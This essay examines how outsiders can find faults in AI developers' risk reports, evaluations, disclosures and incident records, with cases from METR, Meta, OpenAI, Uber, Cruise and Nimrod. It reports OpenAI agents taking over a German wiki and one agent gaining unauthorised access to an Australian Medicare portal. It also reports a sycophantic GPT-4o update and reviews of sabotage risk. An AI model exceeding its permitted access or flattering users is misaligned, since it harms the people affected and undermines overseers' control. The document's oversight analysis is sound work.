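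This October estimate is weaker evidence against the August report than it looks, because it includes three months of progress after the report's cut-off date and measures something different. Anthropic's August statement compared research that uses AI with the same research without it, while METR compared a recent period with an earlier one. METR attributed roughly 80% of the increase to AI, so a crude calculation would put the speed due to AI at 1 + 0.8 = 1.8 times the old rate, which is still below two. The private version of the report is better evidence because it shows what Anthropic believed when it wrote the public sentence.

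Anthropic soon changed its public position. In a securities filing in early November, it wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it stated that it had met the threshold, citing what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

### What the redactions hid

Anthropic could redact non-public information from METR's work, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which accompanied the review, reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to withhold confidential details that might help its competitors move faster. METR listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

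Outsiders can still examine the part of the argument that uses benchmarks. Using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, METR found that scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covered only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. A sceptic with only this evidence could reasonably believe that progress had hardly accelerated.

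METR's confidence came partly from evidence its readers can't see, including its reasons for thinking that AI was now the main cause. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, and said the redacted details could show other laboratories how to go faster. Brinsa reports METR's view that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

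Anthropic's reason for redacting text applies much better to training measurements than to its overall conclusion. A competitor would learn little from the statement that a factor of two was plausible, and by November Anthropic had let METR publish it. Readers can see where text has been blacked out and ask about it, but they cannot tell whether the missing words would strengthen the nearby claim or, as in this case, weaken it.

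### What a public reader could have found

A careful reader could have doubted the August statement from the public report alone. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quoted Anthropic's admission in that report that it was less confident than before because its most concrete task-based tests no longer registered improvements. A flat score on a test that has reached its ceiling doesn't show that progress has slowed.

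The report also contained two results that were hard to reconcile. Model 2, which Anthropic used internally and did not plan to release, scored only 1.5 points higher than the released Mythos 5 on Anthropic's capabilities index. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, estimated that this was about a month of progress. But on a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 50.3%. He guessed that Anthropic had built Model 2 for internal research without giving it a full range of general skills. If so, the index was a poor measure of the ability that mattered most here, which was doing research.

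Anthropic numbered its claims and explained how they fitted together, so readers could also test its reasoning by challenging specific claims. One was that Anthropic would be "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm from severe, widespread misalignment that it did not know about. (A misaligned model acts in ways its developers would consider unethical or otherwise unacceptable.) Mowshowitz objected that a company is unlikely to have guarded against a fault it has failed to notice.

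He could not have worked out the size of the acceleration from any of this. He writes that someone looking only at released models could argue that capability jumped once, with no lasting change of pace. The scores of unreleased models made that argument much harder to defend. METR found it particularly useful to know the date each model became available to most employees, because this puts released and unreleased models on one timeline. Those dates and scores would take up little space in a risk report, though a developer might consider both commercially sensitive.

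Some faults cannot be detected from public information. Anthropic's August report disclosed that the company had run 133 million exchanges with contractors without its bioweapon filters over eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The company also downgraded a safety verdict from its February report. Readers in February could not have discovered the missing filters by reading more closely.

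### METR's earlier reviews

METR had been checking Anthropic's risk reports for a year. Its first review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), addressed the danger that a model might act on its own to undermine the company's work. *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covered a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February *Risk Report*.

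| Date of review | What METR used | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Drafts with and without redactions, and other material | Agreed with Anthropic's assessment of sabotage risk |
| March 2026 | The unredacted report and other material | Anthropic had generally presented the evidence clearly, but some parts needed more analysis |
| May 2026 | The report and non-public material | Agreed that the risk was very low, but not that the report showed it |
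| November 2026 | The private report and extensive internal data | Agreed that the risk was low, but found that the report understated the acceleration |

The May review is the clearest case of a reviewer finding faults in a document. METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one in a survey of how its staff used the model. METR also criticised the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options. It would probably have rejected the report's conclusion based on the report alone. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field of research.

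The miscounted answer probably mattered less than the small sample. In a hypothetical survey with 15 answers, all negative, the 95% upper bound on the true "yes" rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/15), or 18%. Wrongly adding a sixteenth negative answer lowers the bound to 17%. Readers can see that the sample is small from the number of respondents alone, but they normally need the individual answers to catch the miscount.

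METR also noted in May that Anthropic's argument did not account for the possibility that AI would greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. A reader could spot that omission in the text. Six months later, the main dispute was over how large the acceleration was, and measuring it required internal data.

METR reviewed two versions of some of these reports. For the sabotage report, it reviewed the version of 11 February and the one it received on 3 March. In May, it published its original review alongside its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which took account of the changes it expected Anthropic to make. Appendices explain the differences. Such pairs are unusually good evidence of what a reviewer achieved because readers can compare the report before and after, although Anthropic's staff might have noticed some of the same faults themselves.

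The terms of access differed between reviews. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. METR accepts no payment for this work, but AI companies have given it access and free use of their models, and it depends on their willingness to invite it back. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an external review of the August report, but Mowshowitz notes that it had not when the report came out.

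### The version behind a leaderboard score

In April 2025, a short note about the model version revealed a problem with a score Meta reported for Llama 4. Meta announced that its Maverick model had placed second on LMArena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, with a score of 1,417. Meta disclosed in small print that it had used an experimental version "optimized for conversationality", which was not the version people could download.

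Users noticed the note within days, and many had already found that the leaderboard version gave longer answers than the released one and used many emojis. LMArena said that Meta should have made the difference clearer, then tested the released version, which ranked 32nd. Every step in the detection formula worked here, partly because anyone could download the released model and compare it. Without the note, users might have blamed their own settings. Meta's disclosure was accurate but far less prominent than the score.

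Readers also need the developer to state how many variants it tried, because picking the best of many scores inflates the result even if every variant is equally good. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on LMArena before the Llama 4 release, though LMArena disputed parts of the study. If each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 8 points (an invented figure), the best of 27 equal variants will score about 16 points too high on average.

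STREAM, a reporting standard from 2025, lists conditions of this kind for tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues drew it up after consulting 23 experts. It asks developers to state, among other things:

- which ability the test measures and how that relates to a real threat
- how many questions it contains and who graded the answers
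- which version of the model they tested, and with which safeguards switched on
- how hard they tried to get the model's best performance
- how people did on the same test, and who those people were
- what result would have changed their conclusion

The last entry is especially useful to an overseer. If a developer states in advance what score would count as dangerous, anyone can compare it with the result. Otherwise, the developer can always set the threshold above whatever the model scored.

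*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that most of the evaluation reports it examined omitted crucial context, such as the evaluators' backgrounds, conflicts of interest, and type and level of access to the model. METR's recent reviews of Anthropic are unusually informative by that standard, because readers learn who controlled the final text, what METR could see and whether it was paid. This information doesn't reveal faults in the model, but it helps readers judge whether an evaluator who reported no fault could have found one.

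### OpenAI's framework and GPT-5.3-Codex

An earlier promise can be as useful for comparison as a test result. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first of its models that it rated "High" for cybersecurity capability. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework, and therefore SB 53. The group argued that a High rating required safeguards against the model misbehaving inside the company, for example by deceiving staff or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

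OpenAI replied that its framework required those safeguards only when a model had both High cybersecurity capability and long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. The model had not shown such autonomy in indirect tests, and OpenAI's internal experts agreed. The company said it was confident it had complied with the law. It also called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it intended to clarify it. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that had supported SB 53, answered that the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

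The two readings require different evidence:

| Reading of the framework | Condition for the safeguards | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| The Midas Project's | High cybersecurity capability | Anyone who reads the system card |
| OpenAI's | High cybersecurity capability and long-range autonomy | Mainly OpenAI, which had only indirect tests of autonomy |

Two public documents were enough to show a breach if the watchdog was right about the wording, but if OpenAI was right, an outsider would have to judge whether its indirect tests were good enough. A company that finds such an ambiguity before a release could publish the correction first, which would make it much harder to accuse the company of changing the rule to suit the model.

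The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, which left open which reading was correct. The allegation is still good evidence that a system card and a framework are more useful together than apart. It also shows why a developer might prefer a vague framework.

Companies can also change their commitments. Anthropic updated its threshold for automated research shortly before the August report, which described the change. Mowshowitz thought the new wording was acceptable but harder to interpret, and argued that companies should need strong reasons to loosen a rule when they are about to reach its threshold. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and justify any material change to their frameworks within 30 days. An overseer who keeps the old versions can check a release against the rule that applied when it came out.

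### What the transparency indexes count

Two projects count disclosures across many developers. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, such as whether they disclose the sources of their training data. The average score was about 40, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, how people use their models, and the effects of that use.

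The researchers had revised the indicators and added companies, including several that scored badly, so the fall of 18 points doesn't mean that companies withdrew that much information. IBM's score shows that a commercial developer can answer nearly all the questions. But IBM sells mainly to businesses and doesn't compete at the frontier, so openness may hurt it less than it would hurt OpenAI or Anthropic.

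*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with limited supervision. The developers of 25 agents published no internal safety test results, and 23 agents had no information about outside testing. Only four of the 13 most autonomous agents came with any safety evaluation of the agent itself. Many developers build agents on someone else's model and may rely on that model's system card, which can miss faults like the one in OLMo's safety filter.

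Like the counts of cards on Hugging Face, these indexes measure whether an entry exists. They would count Anthropic's August statement that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research as a disclosure, but would not show that the private version was less certain. A regulator with limited staff can still reasonably use low scores to decide where to send questions first.

### Public summaries of training data

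Companies disclose less about training data than about any other subject, and both Europe and California now require a public summary of it. The European Commission's template asks for the main types of data, the largest public datasets, whether the provider licensed private data, and whether it used customers' data or text from other AI models. The provider must also list the top 10% of the internet domains it collected material from, ranked by the amount of content taken, though smaller firms can list fewer.

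Such a list can reveal defects in the data. A list for C4 would have shown that Google's patent search contributed the most text, which is the finding that led Dodge and colleagues to so much machine-translated English. A publisher that finds its website on the list can ask whether the provider respected its refusal to allow copying. But a website missing from the list may be among the other 90% of domains, so its owner can't tell whether the provider used it.

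The size figures are much less useful. A provider may report the amount of text in one of three bands: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. The largest collection in the middle band can be 10,000 times the size of the smallest. C4, with about 156 billion tokens, would fall into the middle band with or without the fifth of its text that the obscenity filter removed.

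California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires a "high-level summary" of the datasets behind a generative AI system. Developers must cover 12 subjects, including sources or owners, copyright, personal information, when they collected the data, and whether they cleaned or modified it. The law doesn't require a list of domains. A developer could cover several of the subjects with phrases such as "publicly available information from the internet", which is true of almost every large language model and so would give an auditor nothing to compare.

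The most serious criticism of these summaries is that a list of sources leaves out the choices that shaped the data. Developers decide which pages to discard, which languages or subjects to repeat, and how to balance code against conversation. Two companies could list identical sources and train very different models on them. Under the European template, providers describe how they removed illegal content and respected copyright, but they need not describe every quality filter. California requires developers to describe cleaning and processing only in general terms. Even when a developer discloses a filter, as C4's makers did, readers may not be able to tell what it removed.

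Developers reasonably object to publishing everything, because they compete partly on their mixture of data. Reporting what share of each kind of text a filter removed would disclose less, because it doesn't reveal the final mixture. The AI Office can also ask for more detail in private, since providers must keep technical documentation for it on how they obtained, selected and cleaned the data. A regulator could start with the public summary, choose a source that looks doubtful, and request the records of what the provider kept and threw away.

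## Incident post-mortems and incident records

After a failure, investigators can trace it back to the design choice, missing test or ignored doubt behind it. They know which fault they are looking for and often have records that no outsider saw beforehand. Post-mortems are therefore good for identifying the item that could have exposed a defect, but they don't reliably show whether an ordinary reader would have picked that item out of a long file.

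### Uber's assumption about pedestrians

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had developed the car's software, and an operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates such accidents to find their causes, not to assign blame. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the NTSB concluded that the probable cause was that the operator had been looking at her phone instead of the road. But it also found that Uber had not adequately managed the risks from its software's limitations.

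The software predicted an object's path partly from a typical goal for that kind of object. A vehicle in a lane, for example, would usually continue along it. The software assigned no such goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, so it had to track a person's movement over time to predict that they would cross. But whenever it reclassified an object, it discarded the object's past positions. The car's logs show how these two design choices combined.

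| Seconds before impact | How the software classified the woman | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not into the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Nowhere, or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

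At the first detection the car was about 107 metres away, travelling at 44 miles an hour (19.8 metres a second). The software allowed braking of up to 7 metres per second squared, so the distance needed to stop was

v² / 2a = 19.8² / (2 × 7) = 28 metres

plus about 13 metres while the braking built up. The car had more than twice the room it needed. When the software finally recognised the emergency, only about 23 metres remained, and it then held back the brakes for another second in case of a false alarm.

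Anyone who knows city streets could have seen the danger in a plain sentence such as "the software does not expect people to cross between crosswalks". Uber's training course prepared operators for jaywalkers, operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered jaywalkers, and Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. Someone who compared the course with the software's list of goals would have noticed that Uber was training operators for a hazard its software did not anticipate.

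Uber's self-driving unit had nobody whose only job was to make that kind of comparison. It had a list of core values, but no safety division, dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan. An overseer can't tell from a statement that a company values safety whether its software expects jaywalkers. An entry listing disabled safety features would have been much more useful, because Uber had disabled the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking while its software was driving. A few months before the crash, Uber had also cut the crew from two people to one.

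No regulator had required any of this information. Arizona asked for a written statement only from companies testing cars with nobody inside, and it had no process for checking those statements. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, invited developers to publish a safety self-assessment covering 12 subjects. Uber published its first one eight months after the crash. The NTSB wanted these self-assessments to be compulsory, and NHTSA (2020) repeated that recommendation in its reply. Making them compulsory would probably have changed little by itself, because the guidance gave developers few specifics and NHTSA did not approve or reject what they wrote.

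The NTSB also found a gap in Uber's records of its operators. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber reviewed video from inside the cars and caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule. It kept records only of the checks that found something, so it could not document how often it checked. Without that number, overseers can't tell how alarming the 18 violations were, because they could have come from 20 checks or from 2,000.

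### Cruise's incomplete crash report

Cruise, a self-driving taxi company owned by General Motors, misled its regulator in an incident report. On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. It did not detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet.

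The next morning, Cruise employees described the crash to NHTSA in a video call without mentioning the dragging. They tried to show a video of the crash, but technical problems kept the part with the dragging from playing. That afternoon Cruise filed a written report that also omitted the dragging, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California (*Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). Cruise gave NHTSA the full video the same day, but a further report ten days after the crash still omitted the dragging.

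Within a day, NHTSA had both Cruise's false account and the video that contradicted it, and only had to watch the video to see the discrepancy. This is a good reason to require raw recordings along with a company's summary. A company also has less to gain from leaving something out when it knows the regulator has the video, although Cruise did so anyway.

The form's wording also helped. It required "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details", so leaving out the dragging was a clear breach. If the form had required only a description of the collision, Cruise could have argued that the dragging was a separate event.

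Cruise admitted the offence and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. Prosecutors deferred the case for three years on condition that Cruise cooperate, run a safety compliance programme and report on it annually. Chapman (2024), in *NHTSA*, reported a separate civil penalty of $1.5 million. California also revoked Cruise's licence, and the company recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software.

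The penalties were for the reporting and could not have prevented the dragging. A description of what the car does after a collision, together with a test in which a dummy lies under the car, would have been most likely to reveal that defect beforehand. A report of how rarely the cars crashed would not have led readers to ask what a car does after a collision.

### OpenAI's missing test for sycophancy

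On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The new version was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is unusually frank about why the company released a sycophantic model update. Willison (2025), a software developer who had found OpenAI's first explanation thin, compared this one to a good post-mortem of a service outage. The update had generally done well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time and was researching related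 problems, but none of its release tests measured sycophancy.

A short calculation shows why good results on other tests were so little help. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an update is sycophantic, and that a test for sycophancy catches 80% of sycophantic models and never raises a false alarm. If the update passes,

P(sycophantic | pass) = (0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 2%

If OpenAI instead runs 50 maths and coding tests that a sycophantic model is just as likely to pass as any other, the chance that the update is sycophantic is still 10% after it passes all 50. A reader who sees 50 good results and no list of untested behaviours may well feel safer than one who sees a single relevant result.

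Nobody can list everything a company has failed to test, so a list of untested behaviors needs a starting point. OpenAI already had one in its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave, which discourages sycophancy. Matching each rule in the Model Spec to a release test would have shown that there was no release test for sycophancy.

The update's training was another clue. It added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI thinks may favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's trials with users also relied partly on these ratings. A model that has learned to win approval tends to do well on a measure of approval, so the trials were poorly suited to detecting the fault that the training was most likely to cause. A reader who knew how the model was trained and what the trials measured could have suspected this without running the model.

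People outside OpenAI had neither piece of information. The company described its safety testing in system cards for big launches, but it had expected this change to be subtle and did not proactively announce it. It later admitted that its release notes contained too little about what had changed, and promised to state known limitations even for small updates and to let doubts about a model's behaviour block a release even when the measurements look good.

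### The wiki and the Medicare portal

In September 2026, outsiders discovered that OpenAI's agents had been writing to a German wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts on it and reconstructed deleted pages from its edit history, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Outsiders could uncover the episode from the wiki's own records, without any document from OpenAI.

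OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters had reported it. Fortune (2026) reported that unnamed employees said they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured employees, and argued that the industry had no standard for disclosing such behaviour. The EU code of practice OpenAI had signed gives that argument some support, because it sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, and The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that the wiki incident does not fit neatly into either category. OpenAI could still have disclosed the incident without a deadline.

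OpenAI soon introduced a process for reporting safety problems internally, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) described six incidents as the first reports under the company's new disclosure framework. By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases, most of them from May or June. It had rated two of the latest cases "critical" but had not discovered or disclosed them until months later, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). Most of the cases may date from May and June because the agents behaved worse then, or only because OpenAI searched those months more thoroughly.

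The best-documented delay concerns an Australian government website with statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. An OpenAI agent that had been asked to research medical spending gained unauthorised access to the site. The government said the agent had not accessed any personal information. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the dates, which come from documents released to the Australian parliament.

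| Event | Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| The agent breaches the portal | 19 June | 0 |
| OpenAI's security team has documented the breach | By 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible | 10 September | 83 |
| The agency's security staff see the email | 11 September | 84 |
| They confirm that the portal is vulnerable | 15 September | 88 |
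| The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials have been told | 19 September | 92 |

OpenAI found the breach by reviewing billions of past agent runs. A rule requiring notice within three days of discovery would have moved the email from day 83 to about day 57 at the latest. To send it even earlier, OpenAI would have had to review its logs sooner. A developer's stated time limit for checking what its agents do on outside systems may therefore matter more to an overseer than its promise to report what it finds. The overseer could compare that limit with the dates of actual incidents.

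A system card for one of OpenAI's public products would not have helped, because this agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of public models. Services Australia might have found the intrusion in its own records, but it didn't. Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) reports that the government's inquiry would also examine why the country's security agencies had missed it.

The email was fairly informative about what the agent had accessed and what OpenAI's review had not found, and it offered a briefing. But OpenAI sent it to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, which staff checked once a day, and nobody opened it for almost 36 hours. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the delay "way too long" and the manner of the notification unacceptable. Writing to a named contact at the agency and telephoning would have taken OpenAI almost no effort. However, the prime minister's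 office did not hear about it until nine days after the email was sent, and most of that time passed after the agency's staff had read the email.

### The Nimrod safety case

A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) examined one that failed. A Royal Air Force Nimrod, a surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006 shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Leaking fuel had probably ignited on a very hot air duct, and the design flaws behind the fire were decades old.

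The Ministry of Defence had commissioned a safety case for the Nimrod only a few years earlier. BAE Systems, the aircraft's maker, did most of the work between 2001 and 2005, and the defence technology company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave, a barrister, concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss.

He traced the failure largely to the assumption that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, which led the people involved to treat the safety case as paperwork to complete. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified, and did not make this clear to its customer when it handed over the work. QinetiQ approved the work without reading BAE's reports. BAE had listed the hazard that destroyed the aircraft but wrongly judged it improbable.

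An auditor who checked only whether the safety case existed, covered the right part of the aircraft and had the adviser's approval would have found nothing wrong. The number of open hazards would have been a better warning, and understanding it required no engineering knowledge. Haddon-Cave also criticised safety cases in general for being too long, relying too little on the people who operate the equipment, and being left unused to go out of date. He suggested calling them "risk cases", so that their authors would look for dangers instead of trying to prove there were none.

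OpenAI adopted safety cases in 2026. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it also described a review that a model must pass before moving from research to use by staff, and again before release. Reviewing a model before the decision is better than writing a document afterward, provided that the reviewers can say no. But the people who write a safety case usually want the model to move forward, just as the Nimrod team wanted to finish. A weak case can also reach the right conclusion, as METR found with one of Anthropic's risk reports, so a good outcome doesn't show that the reasoning was sound.

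The Nimrod case suggests that OpenAI's reviewers could ask how many hazards remained open when a model moved to the next stage, who had read the underlying test reports, and whether any safety case had ever delayed a model. They could also check each safety case against the company's incidents. If a safety case includes the claim that agents will stay within their permitted systems, a breach like the one in Australia should lead to a dated revision of that claim, and without one the safety case is probably a formality.

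The Nimrod flew for decades with the flaws that eventually destroyed it, and its 30-year record made people complacent. AI developers don't have a record that long, but they could easily make the same mistake because their earlier models did no serious harm.

### What incident databases leave out

Overseers who want to look beyond single cases can use public databases of AI incidents. The entries come mostly from news reports, so a failure that nobody publicised is missing. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, covered 109 records that the AI Incident Database added between February and April 2026, and noted that some described earlier events. A rise in new records can therefore mean that the editors are catching up on older incidents.

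Incident totals depend heavily on who is counting. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) combined three databases and, after removing duplicates, counted 9,001 incidents since 2016. Of these, 6,129 came only from the OECD's monitor, which groups news stories automatically, and 2,872 came from the two databases that people curate directly. The paper warns that media coverage overrepresents large companies and the English-speaking world.

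Many records don't identify who was responsible. Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, started with 1,389 incidents from the AI Incident Database, dated 2019 to 2026. The records for 398 incidents named only a generic or individual actor, and for another 400 the researchers could not identify the organisation with enough confidence. Together, these two groups made up 57% of the total. An overseer who finds one of these incidents can't check the system's documentation to see whether its developer had warned about the problem.

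The databases also can't provide failure rates, because they don't record how often people use each system. A model with 50 incidents and a billion users may be safer than one with five incidents and a thousand users. A larger count can also come from closer monitoring, as with medical device recalls.

### Four of 307 incidents in securities filings

Companies listed on US stock markets must tell investors about significant risks and events. Chincholikar and Chawla checked whether known AI failures appear in these mandatory disclosures. They matched 307 of the incidents to 21 listed companies, then searched each company's annual, quarterly and current reports from the 12 months after each incident.

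| Most specific disclosure found | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| Only a related lawsuit, investigation or other legal consequence | 3 | 1.0% |
| Only a general risk of the same kind of technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

The general warnings often matched the incidents only loosely. Only 84 of the 278 covered both the kind of technology and the kind of harm, such as a chatbot and self-harm, while the other 194 covered just one of the two. The researchers did not test whether companies wrote their warnings before or after the incidents, so these figures don't show whether any company had anticipated the problem.

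The finding that specific disclosure is rare seems solid. The researchers read every relevant filing for 40 of the supposedly undisclosed incidents and found nothing that their searches had missed. Results were similar when they excluded the companies with the most incidents or changed the time window. Rechecking the doubtful cases moved one incident, involving General Motors, into the most specific category, raising that category's total from four to five.

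The omissions may have been legal, since companies must disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important, and a single chatbot error is unlikely to matter to an investor in Alphabet. The incidents that companies did disclose mostly had financial or legal consequences. General Motors reported an impact of about $478 million related to Cruise, more than 200 times the combined amount of the two penalties for the misleading report. Some of the other incidents may have appeared in press releases, company blogs or earnings calls, which the study didn't cover.

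Allmendinger and colleagues examined whether a company had warned of the relevant kind of risk before an incident happened. They matched 1,901 incidents to filings, using language models for most of the coding and people to check samples of it.

| | Kind of risk disclosed before the incident | Not disclosed before |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed in the next filing | 845 (44.5%) | 99 (5.2%) |
| Not disclosed in the next filing | 7 (0.4%) | 950 (50.0%) |

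Companies reported fewer than 2% of the incidents themselves. They were much more likely to cover technical failures (67%) than harms to society such as disinformation (2%). Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that companies include a harm in their filings when someone can make them pay for it.

Coverage of a risk is also weak evidence that a warning was useful. Tesla had disclosed the relevant kind of risk before 93% of its incidents, largely because it had long warned investors about accidents involving its driver assistance features. Investors could learn from these warnings that crashes were possible, but not which software version had a fault or on what kind of road. Of the 845 incidents with a warning both before and after, 378 led to no change in the wording and 368 led to changes that added nothing about that kind of risk. An overseer who compared one year's filing with the next would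 usually have found no sign of the incident.

### Hindsight and near misses

Warning signs look more obvious once people know how an accident happened. Suppose a file on a self-driving car lists 200 design assumptions, and a careful reader would find 20 of them worrying. If one of those 20 proves wrong and someone dies as a result, investigators will quote it, and people will wonder how the company could have missed it. But before the accident, the reader had no way of knowing which of the 20 would matter.

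In its sycophancy post-mortem, OpenAI regrets overruling the testers who thought the model felt slightly off, but it doesn't report how often testers had said the same about updates that turned out well. If they said it about every update, their doubts carried no information. OpenAI could find out whether such doubts predict problems by recording them before each release and comparing them with what users later report. This objection applies less to the missing sycophancy test, because the Model Spec had already identified sycophancy as a problem.

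A record of near misses would help with both the hindsight problem and the lack of failure rates. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine examples from safety-critical industries, and treats near-miss reporting and anonymity for people who report as choices that any AI scheme has to make. Accidents are often too rare to reveal a fault in time. In an invented example, a test car fails to yield to one jaywalker in 200, and its operator prevents 99% of the resulting collisions. After 2,000 encounters with jaywalkers,

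P(no collision) = (1 − 0.005 × 0.01)²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 90%

P(no failure to yield) = (1 − 0.005)²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.004%

A company that counts each time the operator had to step in will have about ten warnings, even though its collision count will probably be zero. Uber had a way to count these interventions because it asked its operators to tag unusual events while they drove.

Near misses are awkward to report because the company has to volunteer a failure that nobody else may have noticed. Rules that apply only after serious harm don't cover them, and databases built from the news usually miss them too. OpenAI's published cases are probably the closest to a public near-miss record for AI agents, since some of them, like the wiki incident, did little obvious harm. But OpenAI chose which cases to publish. To calculate a failure rate from the 19 cases, readers would also need OpenAI to disclose how many agent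 runs it searched for each kind of misbehaviour and how many known examples the search missed.
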